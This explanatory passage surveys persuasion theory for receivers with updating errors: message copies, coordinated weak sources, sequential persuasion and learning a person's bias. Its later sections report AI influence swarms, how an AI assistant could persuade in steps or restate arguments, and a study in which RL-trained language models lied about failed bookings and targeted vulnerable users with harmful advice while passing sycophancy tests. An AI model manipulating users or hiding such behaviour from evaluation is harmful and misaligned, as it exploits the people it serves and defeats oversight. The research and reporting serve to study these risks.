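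The judge's mistakes therefore help the prosecutor only if α is smaller than β. In the pooled estimates from urn experiments, α was larger. With the average exponents for signals shown together (α = 0.60, β = 0.20), the prosecutor would get only 35.5% of defendants convicted. The figure is 56.8% with the averages from experiments that rewarded accuracy, and 47.1% with those for signals shown one at a time. All three are below the 60% he gets from a judge who makes no mistakes. The exponents are averages over very different people, so I would not rely on the exact percentages, but they are evidence against the idea that a typical person's updating errors help a sender who has only one message.

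Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested several of these rules in simulated courts. They split trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, into pieces of evidence and prompted language models to judge the cases using a given rule. When the most incriminating evidence came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted 56% of defendants after one round under Bayes' rule, 88% when told to overinfer, and 7% when told to pull its beliefs towards a reference belief. All six models convicted at least as often when overinferring as under Bayes' rule, and five convicted less often when pulling their beliefs towards the reference. The directions of these effects agree with the theory, but the models were following instructions, and no prosecutor had designed the evidence.

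For two kinds of judge in the table, the prosecutor can exceed the listed conviction rate by sending messages in sequence. Kobayashi (2025) proves this for a base-rate neglecter in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) prove it for a conservative judge, who never quite rules out guilt.

### Why no error is best for every sender

A prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt always prefers a less conservative judge, because he can produce in a judge with χ = 0.2 any mix of beliefs that he can produce in one with χ = 0.3. This might suggest that all errors can be ranked by how useful they are to a sender.

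de Clippel and Zhang proved that no such table exists. Take any two different updating rules whose distortion functions are invertible, meaning that each held belief comes from only one Bayesian posterior. Some sender does strictly better with the first rule, and some other sender does strictly better with the second. Bayes' rule is itself one of these rules, so none of these errors makes a person easier to persuade, or harder, in every situation.

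In one example, a manager is deciding whether to start a new venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad, and Abe gathers the information about it. If the manager picks Abe, he earns 1 if the venture is good and loses 2 if it is bad. If she doesn't pick him, he gets nothing. Her interests match Abe's, except that Bob would magnify both her gains and her losses. She therefore drops the venture when her confidence that it is good is low, picks Abe when it is middling, and picks Bob when it is above 80%.

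If he told a Bayesian manager everything, she would choose either Bob or nobody. His best scheme raises her belief to exactly 80% with probability 5/8 and lowers it to 0 otherwise. His expected payoff is then 5/8 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 1/4.

Now suppose the manager is slightly conservative, with χ = 0.1. A report that should make her 83.3% sure brings her to only 80%, so Abe can reveal more, and avoid more of the bad ventures, without losing the job to Bob. He sends that report three times in five and earns 3/5 × (5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 2), or 3/10.

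By the same arithmetic, his payoff rises to 1/2 at a χ of 0.4, where he can reveal everything and still keep her at 80%. It stays at 1/2 until χ passes 2/3. Beyond that, even proof of a good venture does not persuade her, and he earns nothing.

The general proof uses the fact that the same held belief corresponds to different true probabilities under two different updating rules. Suppose a receiver starts from a prior of 30% and takes a certain action only when she is exactly 50% sure of guilt. When she takes it, the true probability of guilt is 50% if she is Bayesian and 39.6% if she has the base-rate neglect in the table. A sender who gains 1 from the action when the defendant is guilty and loses 0.8 when the defendant is innocent expects to gain 0.1 from it with the Bayesian receiver and lose 0.09 with the biased one. A sender who gains 1 when the defendant is innocent and loses 1.2 when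 the defendant is guilty expects to lose 0.1 with the Bayesian receiver and gain 0.13 with the biased one.

The result depends on allowing odd payoffs like these, and few real people act only at one exact belief. A seller usually wants a sale whether or not the product suits the buyer, which rules out many of the reversals, including Abe's. Even so, which of two errors helps the persuader more can change with how sure the receiver must be before she acts. At a conviction threshold of 0.4, the prosecutor gets 98.7% of defendants convicted by the judge with base-rate neglect and 86.1% by the one who overinfers. At a threshold of 0.75, the figures are 45.3% and 56.5%. Base-rate neglect starts the judge closer to convicting, while overinference amplifies the evidence, which matters more when the threshold is high. Knowing a receiver's error is therefore of limited use to the prosecutor unless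 he also knows her threshold.

### When a bare recommendation fails

With a Bayesian receiver, the sender can simply recommend an action without giving reasons. If several messages would all lead her to convict, he can replace them with the single message "convict" and she will still convict. Economists call this the revelation principle. It simplifies the search for the best scheme, since he needs no more messages than she has actions.

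The principle can break down when the receiver makes mistakes. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be innocent, guilty alone, or guilty with an accomplice, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 75% likely. She overinfers, with α = 1 and β = 2, so she squares every likelihood. The investigation returns "alone" for every defendant who acted alone and "accomplice" for every defendant who had one. For an innocent defendant, it returns one of the two at random.

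The likelihoods of the message "alone" are 1/2 for innocent, 1 for alone and 0 for accomplice, so the correct probability of guilt stays at 2/3. The judge squares the likelihoods to get 1/4, 1 and 0, and arrives at an 80% probability of guilt. She also reaches 80% after "accomplice", so she convicts everyone. If the prosecutor merges the two messages into a plain "convict", he sends it in every case. The judge correctly treats it as uninformative, stays at 2/3 and acquits everyone.

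When a sender merges two messages, the correct posterior for the merged message lies on the straight line between the two original posteriors. A Bayesian who would convict at both ends of that line would convict at every point between them, and so would also convict after the merged message. Here, the distortion moves the receiver's held belief after the merged message off the line between the two original held beliefs. Every point on that line puts innocence at 20%, but the held belief after the merged message puts it at 33%.

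de Clippel and Zhang show that the principle survives if the distortion turns straight lines into straight lines. Conservatism does this, and so does Grether's rule with β = 1, whatever the value of α. With only two states, it is enough that a higher Bayesian posterior always produces a higher held belief, so the calculations for the five judges are safe. With three or more states and any β other than 1, there are cases where direct recommendations fall short. The sender may then need more messages than there are actions, but when a best scheme exists, he never needs more messages than there are states.

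So the two exponents in Grether's rule have different effects. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, find something similar with a more general rule that distorts the prior with one curve and the signal probabilities with another. Distorting the prior leaves the general form of the best scheme unchanged, but the shape of the curve for signal probabilities has a large effect on which states the sender fully reveals.

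*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a sender who chooses the error. A forecaster publishes probabilities, and a user takes them at face value. Perfect calibration would mean that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, but the forecaster may miss by a small amount on average. Feng and Tang show that this is equivalent to persuading a receiver whose bias the sender sets separately for each message, within a limit on the total. They recover a version of the revelation principle for this problem. In the prosecutor's case, an average error of five percentage points would be enough to raise convictions from 60% to 70%. He would announce a 50% chance of guilt for 70 defendants in 100, of whom 30 are guilty, and a 0% chance for the rest.

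### A sender who is unsure of the error

A sender rarely knows the receiver's error exactly. If he can assign a probability to each possible error, he can draw the payoff curve for each one, average the curves weighted by those probabilities, and stretch the string over the average curve.

Suppose the judge is either Bayesian or conservative with χ = 0.3. The averaged curve has two steps, one at 0.5 and one at 0.586. If the prosecutor aims for 0.586, he wins a conviction 51.2% of the time from either judge. If he aims for 0.5, he wins one 60% of the time from the Bayesian judge and never from the conservative one. Aiming for 0.5 is therefore better only if he is more than 85% sure that the judge is Bayesian. If the two types are equally likely, it gets him a conviction only 30% of the time.

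He has to be so sure because, as Pan and colleagues emphasise, aiming too low hurts him far more than aiming too high. If he aims for 0.60 with a judge who needs 0.586, he gets 50% instead of 51.2%. If he aims for 0.58, he gets nothing. An uncertain sender therefore has a selfish reason to make his messages more informative than he thinks they need to be.

de Clippel and Zhang prove that when a sender cares only about the receiver's action, persuading a conservative receiver, who updates too little, is the same problem as persuading a Bayesian with different preferences. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, a conservative judge who convicts when her belief in guilt reaches 0.5 and a Bayesian judge who convicts at 0.586 react identically to every investigation, so the prosecutor doesn't need to know which of them he faces.

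To test whether it helps to prepare for several kinds of receiver, Cheng and colleagues trained small language models as prosecutors, some against Bayesian courts only and others against a mixture of courts with different updating rules. The models trained on the mixture moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further on average than the others, even when GPT-5-mini played the court. In case studies, they had learned to stress causal links, anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully.

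### Robust persuasion

A sender who cannot assign probabilities to the receiver's errors can instead maximize his guaranteed payoff. Suppose he is confident only that the receiver's belief lies within ε of the Bayesian posterior. For each posterior, he assumes the receiver holds the belief in that range that gives him the lowest payoff, draws the resulting payoff curve, and stretches the string over it as before. This raises the prosecutor's target from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε. If the judge's belief may be off by five percentage points, the prosecutor aims for 0.55 and secures convictions in 54.5% of cases.

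Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, study how much small errors can matter in general. Their receiver may take any action that is close to the best one, which covers beliefs slightly off the Bayesian posterior as well as careless choices. If each action is the receiver's only best choice in some state, small errors can lower or raise the payoff of a sender who prepares for them only slightly. For example, if the judge's five-point error always favoured the prosecutor, the prosecutor could aim for a belief of 0.45 and raise the conviction rate to 66.7%.

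The condition on actions matters. In the counterexample, the action the sender wants is never strictly better for the receiver than the alternative. The sender's payoff of 1/2 in the standard model depends on the assumption that the receiver breaks ties in his favour. If she breaks them the other way, he gets nothing under any scheme.

Guarding against the worst case can also be a poor policy. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) study a sender who is slightly unsure of what the receiver wants. In their example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or not, and she values a long-term contract at 1 and a short-term one at 0.1. A recruiter who was certain she was qualified would be almost indifferent between the two contracts, and she does not know which one he would prefer. If she plans for the worst, she gives up on the long-term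 contract and settles for the short-term one, which she secures two times in three by bringing him to a 75% belief that she is qualified. If he was in fact willing to offer the long-term contract, she loses at least 0.4 by being cautious. Revealing everything would have risked a loss of less than 0.1. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that such fragile cases are exceptional, and that a little uncertainty about preferences usually makes little difference to the sender.

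These reassurances apply to small errors, but some of the five judges make larger ones. The judge who underinfers holds a belief of 50% when she should be at 70%. To be sure of a conviction from any of the five after a "guilty" result, a prosecutor would need that result to justify a belief of 70%, and he would then convict 42.9% of defendants whichever judge he faced. If he knew he faced the judge with base-rate neglect, he could convict 75.8%.

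## Repeating, splitting and coordinating messages

So far the prosecutor has sent the judge a single result. A sender who can send several messages can make one piece of evidence look like many. He can also choose each message after seeing how the receiver responded to the last one.

### Copies of one signal

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and then sees five posts that support it. Each post alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but all five repeat the same report, so her belief should rise only to 39.1%. If she treats the posts as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times, or by about 7.6 in total, and her belief rises to 76.5%.

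The prosecutor can do the same to a judge whose only error is correlation neglect. He runs one test and has several experts report its result, and she takes their reports for separate tests. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, work out his best design. If he sends m copies, the test can return "guilty" for this share of innocent defendants:

(prior odds of guilt)^(1/m)

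With prior odds of guilt of 3 to 7 and five copies, the prosecutor wins convictions against all 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and, on average, 59.1 of the 70 innocent ones (84.4%).

| Copies | Likelihood ratio of each copy | Convictions per 100 | Truly guilty among the convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 60 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.53 | 75.8 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 89.1 | 33.7% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 94.3 | 31.8% |

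A judge who knew that the five reports came from one test would put the probability of guilt at 33.7% and acquit everyone, so all 89 convictions depend on the actual judge's error.

Counting two copies as independent evidence has the same effect as overinference with β = 2, so the second row matches the 75.8% that the prosecutor got from the judge who overinfers. But here the prosecutor sets the size of the error by choosing how many copies to send.

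Copies of a message can also overcome the typical errors that limit a sender with only one. With the average exponents from experiments that showed signals together, five copies would raise the conviction rate from 35.5% to 72.1%, above the 60% the sender gets from a Bayesian judge. This calculation assumes that the judge completely ignores that the copies share a source. It probably also overstates the effect of many copies, since people respond too little to the number of signals.

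Copies are also risky for the prosecutor, because some people notice a shared source, as some participants did in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment. If the judge notices, the weak test that suits five copies wins him no cases, while a single stronger test would have won 60% of them. Five copies are the better choice only if she is more than 67% likely to miss the shared source.

### Misleading the receiver whatever the truth is

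The prosecutor wants the same verdict in every case, so sending copies of the same message is enough. Levy and colleagues prove that with enough copies, he can bring the judge to any single belief he chooses with probability close to 1. A sender who wants the receiver to be wrong has a harder task, because he needs her to believe different things in different states of the world.

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A traveller crosses if she is at least two-thirds sure it is safe, turns back if she is at most one-third sure, and otherwise waits. A saboteur wants her to cross when the bridge is unsafe and turn back when it is safe. He controls sources that each report "safe" or "unsafe", and she knows how often each one is right.

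With only one source, the sender's best choice is to make it accurate two times in three. The receiver then follows its report and is wrong one time in three. A less accurate source would mislead her less often, because she would wait rather than act on its reports.

With two sources, he can have one copy the other. Each is right only 58.6% of the time, so one report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.41, but two matching reports multiply her odds by 2, which is enough to bring her to a decision. She now decides wrongly 41% of the time. More copies would bring this rate closer to one half without reaching it, because a report of "safe" can raise her belief that the bridge is safe only if the sources give it more often when the bridge is safe than when it isn't.

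To reach an error rate of one half, the saboteur needs sources that sometimes contradict each other. He uses three, each right two times in three. When the bridge is safe, all three report "safe" half of the time. The other half of the time, two report "unsafe" and one reports "safe". The traveller cancels one "unsafe" against the "safe", which leaves a single "unsafe", so her belief that the bridge is safe falls to one third and she turns back. When the bridge is unsafe, he reverses the reports. She therefore makes the wrong choice half the time, even though each source is right exactly as often as she thinks.

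His success rate equals each source's error rate divided by the share of sources that are wrong when he misleads her.

| Sources | Error rate of each | Wrong reports when he misleads her | How often he misleads her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 1 of 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 2 of 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 6 of 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 47.1% | 53 of 100 | 89% |

The first four rows come from Levy and colleagues, and the last applies their method to a hundred sources. The rule explains why the saboteur wants sources that are weak and negatively correlated, meaning that some point one way and others the opposite way. Weak sources have an error rate close to one half, and negative correlation keeps the share of wrong reports just above one half. As both figures approach one half, their ratio approaches 1.

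This would not work with strong sources, because two sources that are never wrong can never contradict each other. But a hundred sources that each barely beat a coin toss can split 53 to 47 most of the time, and a traveller who thinks they are independent treats the six extra reports as real evidence.

The general theorem covers any finite number of states. The sender picks a target belief for each state, and as the number of signals grows, the probability that the receiver ends up arbitrarily close to the target for the true state approaches 1. In the proof, each of m signals names one of n states and is right with probability 1/n + 1/√m, so each signal becomes nearly uninformative as m grows.

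Checking the sources one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, because each is exactly as accurate as the traveller believes. The deception comes from how the reports are coordinated. With three sources, someone who knows the pattern can even work out the truth every time, because unanimous reports are always right and two-to-one majorities are always wrong.

Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case. It assumes that the receiver ignores correlation entirely, and that the sender can use as many signals as he wants and commit to the whole joint scheme. The receiver must also know each source's accuracy. In practice she would learn this from a track record, which could also reveal the scheme. In the ten-source version, she would see only splits of ten to none or six to four, whereas independent sources would often split seven to three. Plain copying is the more realistic threat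 because it needs much less coordination and leaves no such pattern.

### Persuasion in steps

Splitting a message into steps never helps against a Bayesian, because the sender can replace a sequence of tests with one test that produces the same final beliefs. Splitting can help against a conservative receiver if she treats her belief after each message as the prior for the next, as Azrieli and Das assume.

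Even the order of the evidence affects her final belief. Suppose she starts at 50% with a χ of 0.5 and sees one signal for a claim and one against it, each right 75% of the time. The signals cancel out, so she should end at 50%. Instead, she ends at 49.1% if the supporting signal comes first and 50.9% if it comes last. Because the same Bayesian posterior can now correspond to two different held beliefs, the prosecutor can no longer find his best scheme by redrawing one payoff curve.

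A seller can gain from this without lying. Suppose his product is equally likely to be good or bad, and his profit rises in proportion to the buyer's confidence that it is good. She again has a χ of 0.5. If he sends a single message, her average belief is 50% however he designs it. Suppose he instead proves to her whether the product is good and, if it is, proves it a second time. Her belief falls to 25% if the product is bad and rises to 75% and then 87.5% if it is good, so the average is 56.25%. Repeating the good news indefinitely would raise the average to 62.5%, and Azrieli and Das found a scheme that reaches 63.5%.

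The prosecutor can get more convictions from the conservative judge with a χ of 0.3 by testing in steps. She convicts 51.2% of defendants after his best single test. Defendants who test "innocent" are certainly innocent, but the judge still gives each a 9% chance of being guilty. The prosecutor therefore runs a second test on them, designed to flag every guilty defendant and 4.7% of innocent ones. A "guilty" result raises the judge's belief in guilt from 9% to 50%, just enough for her to convict. The share of defendants convicted rises to 53.5%, and every extra conviction is a mistake because everyone retested is innocent. A third test would add about half a percentage point.

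These gains are limited. If the defendant is innocent, no sequence of tests can raise a conservative judge's belief in guilt on average, so her belief can reach the 50% she needs to convict in at most 60% of innocent cases. If all the guilty defendants are convicted too, the limit is 72 convictions in 100. A judge who mistakes copies for independent evidence has no such limit.

Repetition can also help the receiver. The judge with a χ of 0.75 was only 47.5% sure of guilt after conclusive proof, so she acquitted everyone. If the prosecutor shows her the proof a second time, her certainty rises to 60.6% and she correctly convicts.

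Whether the sender gains from splitting a message into steps depends on how the receiver combines them. If she adds up the evidence correctly and makes her error only once, at the end, he gains nothing from the steps. If each new message pulls her back towards her original prior, he will find it harder to gain from them. Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Sarnoff in which many subjects did not treat their latest belief as a complete summary of what they had seen, so their model does not describe everyone.

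### When delay helps the sender

With Grether's rule, a sender may gain by waiting. Kobayashi shows that this depends on α, the weight on the prior. For example, the prosecutor could send the judge a message with no evidence in it before he runs his test, and she would update after each.

| Judge | Convictions with the test at once | Convictions after an empty message |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 1 | 75.8% | 86.6% |
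| α = 0.88, β = 0.53 | 47.1% | 50.3% |
| α = 1, β = 1 | 60% | 60% |
| α = 1.5, β = 1 | 49.6% | 40.4% |

As before, an empty message raises the belief of the judge with an α of 0.5 from 30% to 39.6%. She then discounts this new belief too when the test result arrives. The gain is about three percentage points in the second row, which uses the average exponents from urn experiments that showed signals one at a time.

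A judge with an α of 1.5 gives her prior too much weight, so an empty message lowers her belief in guilt to 22%. Delay hurts the prosecutor only if someone forces it on him, because otherwise he can run the test at once.

When α is exactly 1, timing makes no difference, whatever β is. If the judge overinfers from every signal, the prosecutor gets the same 75.8% whether he hurries or waits. Her rule is divisible, meaning she reaches the same belief whether she processes two signals in turn or as one combined signal. Yang and Yang prove in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) that divisible rules, which do not include conservatism, are the only ones that never give a sender a reason to care about timing.

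Taken literally, the model implies that if the prosecutor sent enough empty messages, the belief of a judge with any α below 1 would drift towards 50%, and the prosecutor could get almost everyone convicted. Kobayashi considers such outcomes unnatural and suggests limiting the number of steps or using another rule. The experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues also suggests that honestly labelled empty messages would have little effect, so a sender would need empty messages that look like evidence.

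### Many accounts with one source

Copies of a message need to appear to come from several sources while their single origin stays hidden. Fake accounts, planted articles and teams of AI agents can all achieve this, and AI has made them cheaper to produce. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that coordinated agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus, though they did not regard the outcome as settled.

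An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 comes close to the model. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026), its operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the names of invented journalists. To a reader who saw the same message in several of those outlets, one source would have looked like several. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) adds that the operation also posted comments in bulk, and describes a separate Russian operation built around a fake think tank.

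Such campaigns can also draw on real public concerns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably run from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. In August 2026 the social network X said it had found 200,000 linked Chinese bot accounts. Only about 200 of them posted anti-AI content, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026).

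People ran the operations that OpenAI exposed, using a chatbot as a tool, but some newer campaigns largely run themselves. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times article, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents built on Chinese open-source models. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages with little human help. The article, which relied on US officials and security researchers, called the campaigns crude.

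*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, calling such a system a swarm only if its agents keep identities or roles over time, share information, adapt to the responses they get and pursue a common goal with some autonomy. Adaptation matters most for the theory here because it would let a sender combine copies with step-by-step persuasion.

None of these cases shows that the messages changed anyone's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The evidence so far shows that senders can produce coordinated messages in bulk, which is only one of the theorem's assumptions.

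Readers of the planted articles may have updated correctly and been mistaken only about the scheme. The copies move a reader who has no reason to suspect a common source just as far as they would move someone with correlation neglect. If both learn of the common source, the first reader corrects her belief, while the person with correlation neglect still counts each copy separately.

### One long conversation

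A long conversation with one AI assistant instead has the structure of persuasion in steps. The assistant receives each reply before it produces the next message, so it can continue until the user agrees and then stop. Like the seller, it can mention bad news once and return to good news several times without stating anything false. It can also send copies by restating one argument in new words or citing several pages that draw on the same study.

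These tactics work on people with different biases. Repeated proof moves a user who updates too little, filler works on one who neglects base rates, and restated arguments work on one who counts each restatement as new evidence. An assistant that used the wrong tactic would gain little, but a long conversation gives it many replies from which to infer the user's bias.

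## How a system can learn a person's updating error from her choices

A sender never observes a receiver's belief, so he has to infer her updating error from her choices. Each choice shows only whether her belief is above or below the point where she would switch actions.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, give an example of how a choice can reveal the size of an error. A bag holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A woman draws one, flips it and gets heads, so the probability that she holds the fair coin should fall from 50% to 36%. She can now pay $1 for a second flip that returns $1.40 if it lands heads. With the correct belief, she would expect to gain six cents. She would expect to lose money only if she thought the fair coin was more than 46% likely. If she declines, and cares only about her expected winnings, her belief has moved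 at most a quarter of the way to the Bayesian posterior, which means her χ in the conservatism formula is at least 0.75.

### Testing for one suspected error

To test a person for a particular χ, Chen and colleagues send her a message that would leave someone with exactly that χ indifferent between two actions, and then see which one she takes.

The marketplace that warns merchants about fraud can test whether a merchant's χ is above or below 0.3. A quarter of orders are fraudulent, and a merchant asks for extra verification if she thinks fraud is at least 60% likely. Otherwise she ships the order. The marketplace warns her about every fraudulent order and one honest order in nine, so the correct belief after a warning is 75%. A merchant with a χ of exactly 0.3 would instead believe fraud is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 75% = 60% likely, and would be indifferent between verifying and shipping. If she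 verifies an order after a warning, her χ is at most 0.3. If she ships it, her χ is at least 0.3.

Orders without a warning reveal nothing, because she ships them whatever her χ is. The marketplace therefore has to wait for a warning, and the expected number of messages is

1 + (threshold − prior) / (prior × (1 − χ))

Here that is 1 + 0.35 / (0.25 × 0.7) = 3. The number rises with the suspected χ and reaches 4 when χ is 0.53. The test doesn't work for higher values of χ, because even proof of fraud would leave the merchant's belief below 60%.

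A series of such tests can estimate χ by binary search, halving the range of possible values each time. Six tests would narrow the range to less than 0.01 and would take roughly 14 to 24 messages. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any one suspected value, a sender who adapts his scheme as he goes can do no better than one who repeats the best fixed scheme. They also show how to compute that scheme for any finite number of states and actions. Sometimes a single message is enough. For example, if the merchant could also cancel an order and normally chose to verify, the marketplace might be able to design two messages that each put her on the edge of a different decision.

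### Learning while persuading

Chen and colleagues want to measure bias, for instance to learn how much it contributes to political disagreement. A marketplace that wants merchants to verify orders has a harder problem, because a message that is good for testing a merchant may be bad at persuading her. Pan and colleagues study this conflict over a long series of orders. They judge a method by its regret, the expected number of verifications the marketplace loses compared with one that knew χ from the start.

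Suppose the merchant's χ is 0.3, so she verifies an order only if a warning justifies a belief of at least 75% that it is fraudulent, and the best scheme gets her to verify a third of orders. A marketplace that assumed she was Bayesian would design warnings that justify a belief of only 60%. It would warn her about two in nine honest orders and expect her to verify 42% of all orders. But each warning would leave her only 49.5% sure of fraud, so she would ship every order without verifying it.

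As with the prosecutor, aiming too high is a much smaller mistake than aiming too low. Aiming for 0.80 reduces the share of orders she verifies from 33.3% to 31.3%, while aiming for 0.74 reduces it to zero.

Binary search does not account for this difference. Over T orders, the marketplace needs to know χ to within about 1/T to keep the remaining error from adding up, which takes about log₂ T halvings, or 20 for a million orders. Each guess that is too bold loses up to one verification on average, so regret can grow in proportion to log T. This merchant is a bad case because the fourth guess happens to be exactly 0.3, but the marketplace cannot tell, so it keeps halving the range and every later guess is too bold.

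In Pan and colleagues' method, safe exploration, the marketplace starts by guessing the highest χ at which persuasion is possible, 0.53, and lowers the guess in equal steps until a warning fails. The true χ must then lie between the last two guesses. The marketplace returns to the higher, more cautious guess, squares the step size and repeats the search.

| Pass | Step size | Warnings that work | Warnings that fail | Remaining range for χ |
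|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.033 to 0.533 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0.283 to 0.533 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 3 | 1 | 0.283 to 0.346 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 11 | 1 | 0.299 to 0.303 |

These four passes take about 55 messages on average and produce 14 verifications. A marketplace that knew χ would have got about 18 in that time. If the marketplace that is still learning χ now stopped searching and used the cautious end of the range, it would get 33.2% of orders verified, almost the maximum.

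Each pass includes at most one failed warning, and the successful ones add only a small total loss. A pass that begins with a range of length L and uses steps of L² needs at most about 1/L steps, each with a loss at most proportional to L. The loss per pass therefore stays below a fixed limit however small the steps become. The step size shrinks so quickly that the number of passes grows only as log log T. Six passes are enough for either a million or a billion orders, while binary search needs about 20 halvings for a million and 30 for a billion.

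Pan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log log T. They assume the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere in the possible range, and divide the orders into phases. Each phase ends at the first failed warning or after a set number of successes (1 in the first phase, then 3, 15, 255 and so on). If the marketplace aims below the midpoint of the remaining range, its warning has an even chance of failing. If it always aims above the midpoint, there is an even chance that it is being more cautious than necessary, and the phase is long enough for the small losses from this to add up. Either way, each phase adds at least a fixed amount of regret on average, and the number of phases grows as log log T.

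The same rate holds for problems with more states and actions. The sender first narrows the range with Chen and colleagues' test and then switches to safe exploration.

### What the sender must already know

These results assume that the merchant has one fixed χ, that the marketplace knows her prior and preferences, and that she always takes the action her belief favours. They also assume that she treats each order separately. A merchant who understood the method might ignore some warnings on purpose, so that the marketplace would think she is more conservative than she is and send her more informative warnings.

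Real choices are less regular, and random mistakes would affect safe exploration unevenly. If the merchant mistakenly ships an order, the marketplace concludes that she is more conservative than she is and sends stronger warnings than she needs. If she mistakenly verifies one after a warning that was too weak, the marketplace rules out her true χ and may settle on warnings that never work. Pan and colleagues leave noisy choices as an open problem.

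Preferences matter because a conservative merchant and a Bayesian one who finds verification expensive can react identically to every warning, like the conservative and Bayesian judges earlier. The marketplace does not need to know which it faces as long as the prior stays the same. But if it moves to a type of order with a 40% fraud rate, the conservative merchant needs a posterior of only 69%, while the Bayesian one still needs 75%. A marketplace that has mistaken the Bayesian merchant for the conservative one will aim for 69% and fail to persuade her.

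Learning about conservatism is also fairly harmless, since a conservative merchant demands stronger evidence than a Bayesian would, and Pan and colleagues show that persuasion never leaves her worse off than silence. But when a person chooses between two actions, a sender could use a similar search to exploit a different error. If the judge neglects base rates, the prosecutor could start with strong evidence and gradually weaken it until she acquitted. He would find that she convicts when the true probability of guilt is only 39.6%. Pan and colleagues prove their bounds only for conservatism, but this example shows that a sender can exploit an error without identifying it.

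### Adversaries trained on human choices

A system can also look for weaknesses without starting from a formula for them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network towards a chosen outcome, because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new participants.

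In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face appeared when they earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could decide when. It learned to put rewards on the target square when the participant was likely to choose that square, and on the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one, so she rarely saw the other square's rewards. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

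Participants could have been steered this way without updating badly. Someone who assumes that each square gives rewards at a steady rate has good reason to prefer the one that has given her more. She is mistaken about how the rewards are assigned, much like a judge who misunderstands the prosecutor's scheme.

The same approach worked in two other tasks. In a test of attention, participants had to press a key for most shapes and hold back for a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only the timing of the rare shapes, without receiving any information about the individual participant. In an investment game, an adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid participants generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalise earnings, made the outcome fairer.

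An adversary of this kind needs a good model of the person it is trying to influence. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested adversaries on their model of human choosers, the version trained on that model drew 76% of choices to the target option, while the version trained against a standard learning algorithm drew only 58%. They also warn that an adversary may push people into situations that the training data did not cover, where the model's predictions are less reliable.

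Later work suggests that ordinary behaviour can reveal who is vulnerable before any manipulation starts. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted much smaller and more interpretable networks to behaviour in the choice task and the attention task. A measure of people's behaviour beforehand correlated at −0.60 with their susceptibility, accounting for about a third of the variation. The 36% who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. A platform could use this measure to select its targets. George and colleagues propose that auditors fit similar networks to users' behaviour logs and look for unusual drift.

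### Training on users' approval

An AI assistant can learn to treat people differently without a separate model of their choices. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn positive ratings from simulated users. One assistant learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings.

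In the most relevant experiment, simulated users asked an assistant for personal advice. Some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the assistant learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate answers. It did this without needing to be told that those users were gullible, and nobody had asked it to find vulnerable people. It earned the highest ratings by giving each group what it rewarded.

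Because the assistant behaved well with almost everyone, its harmful behavior was also hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

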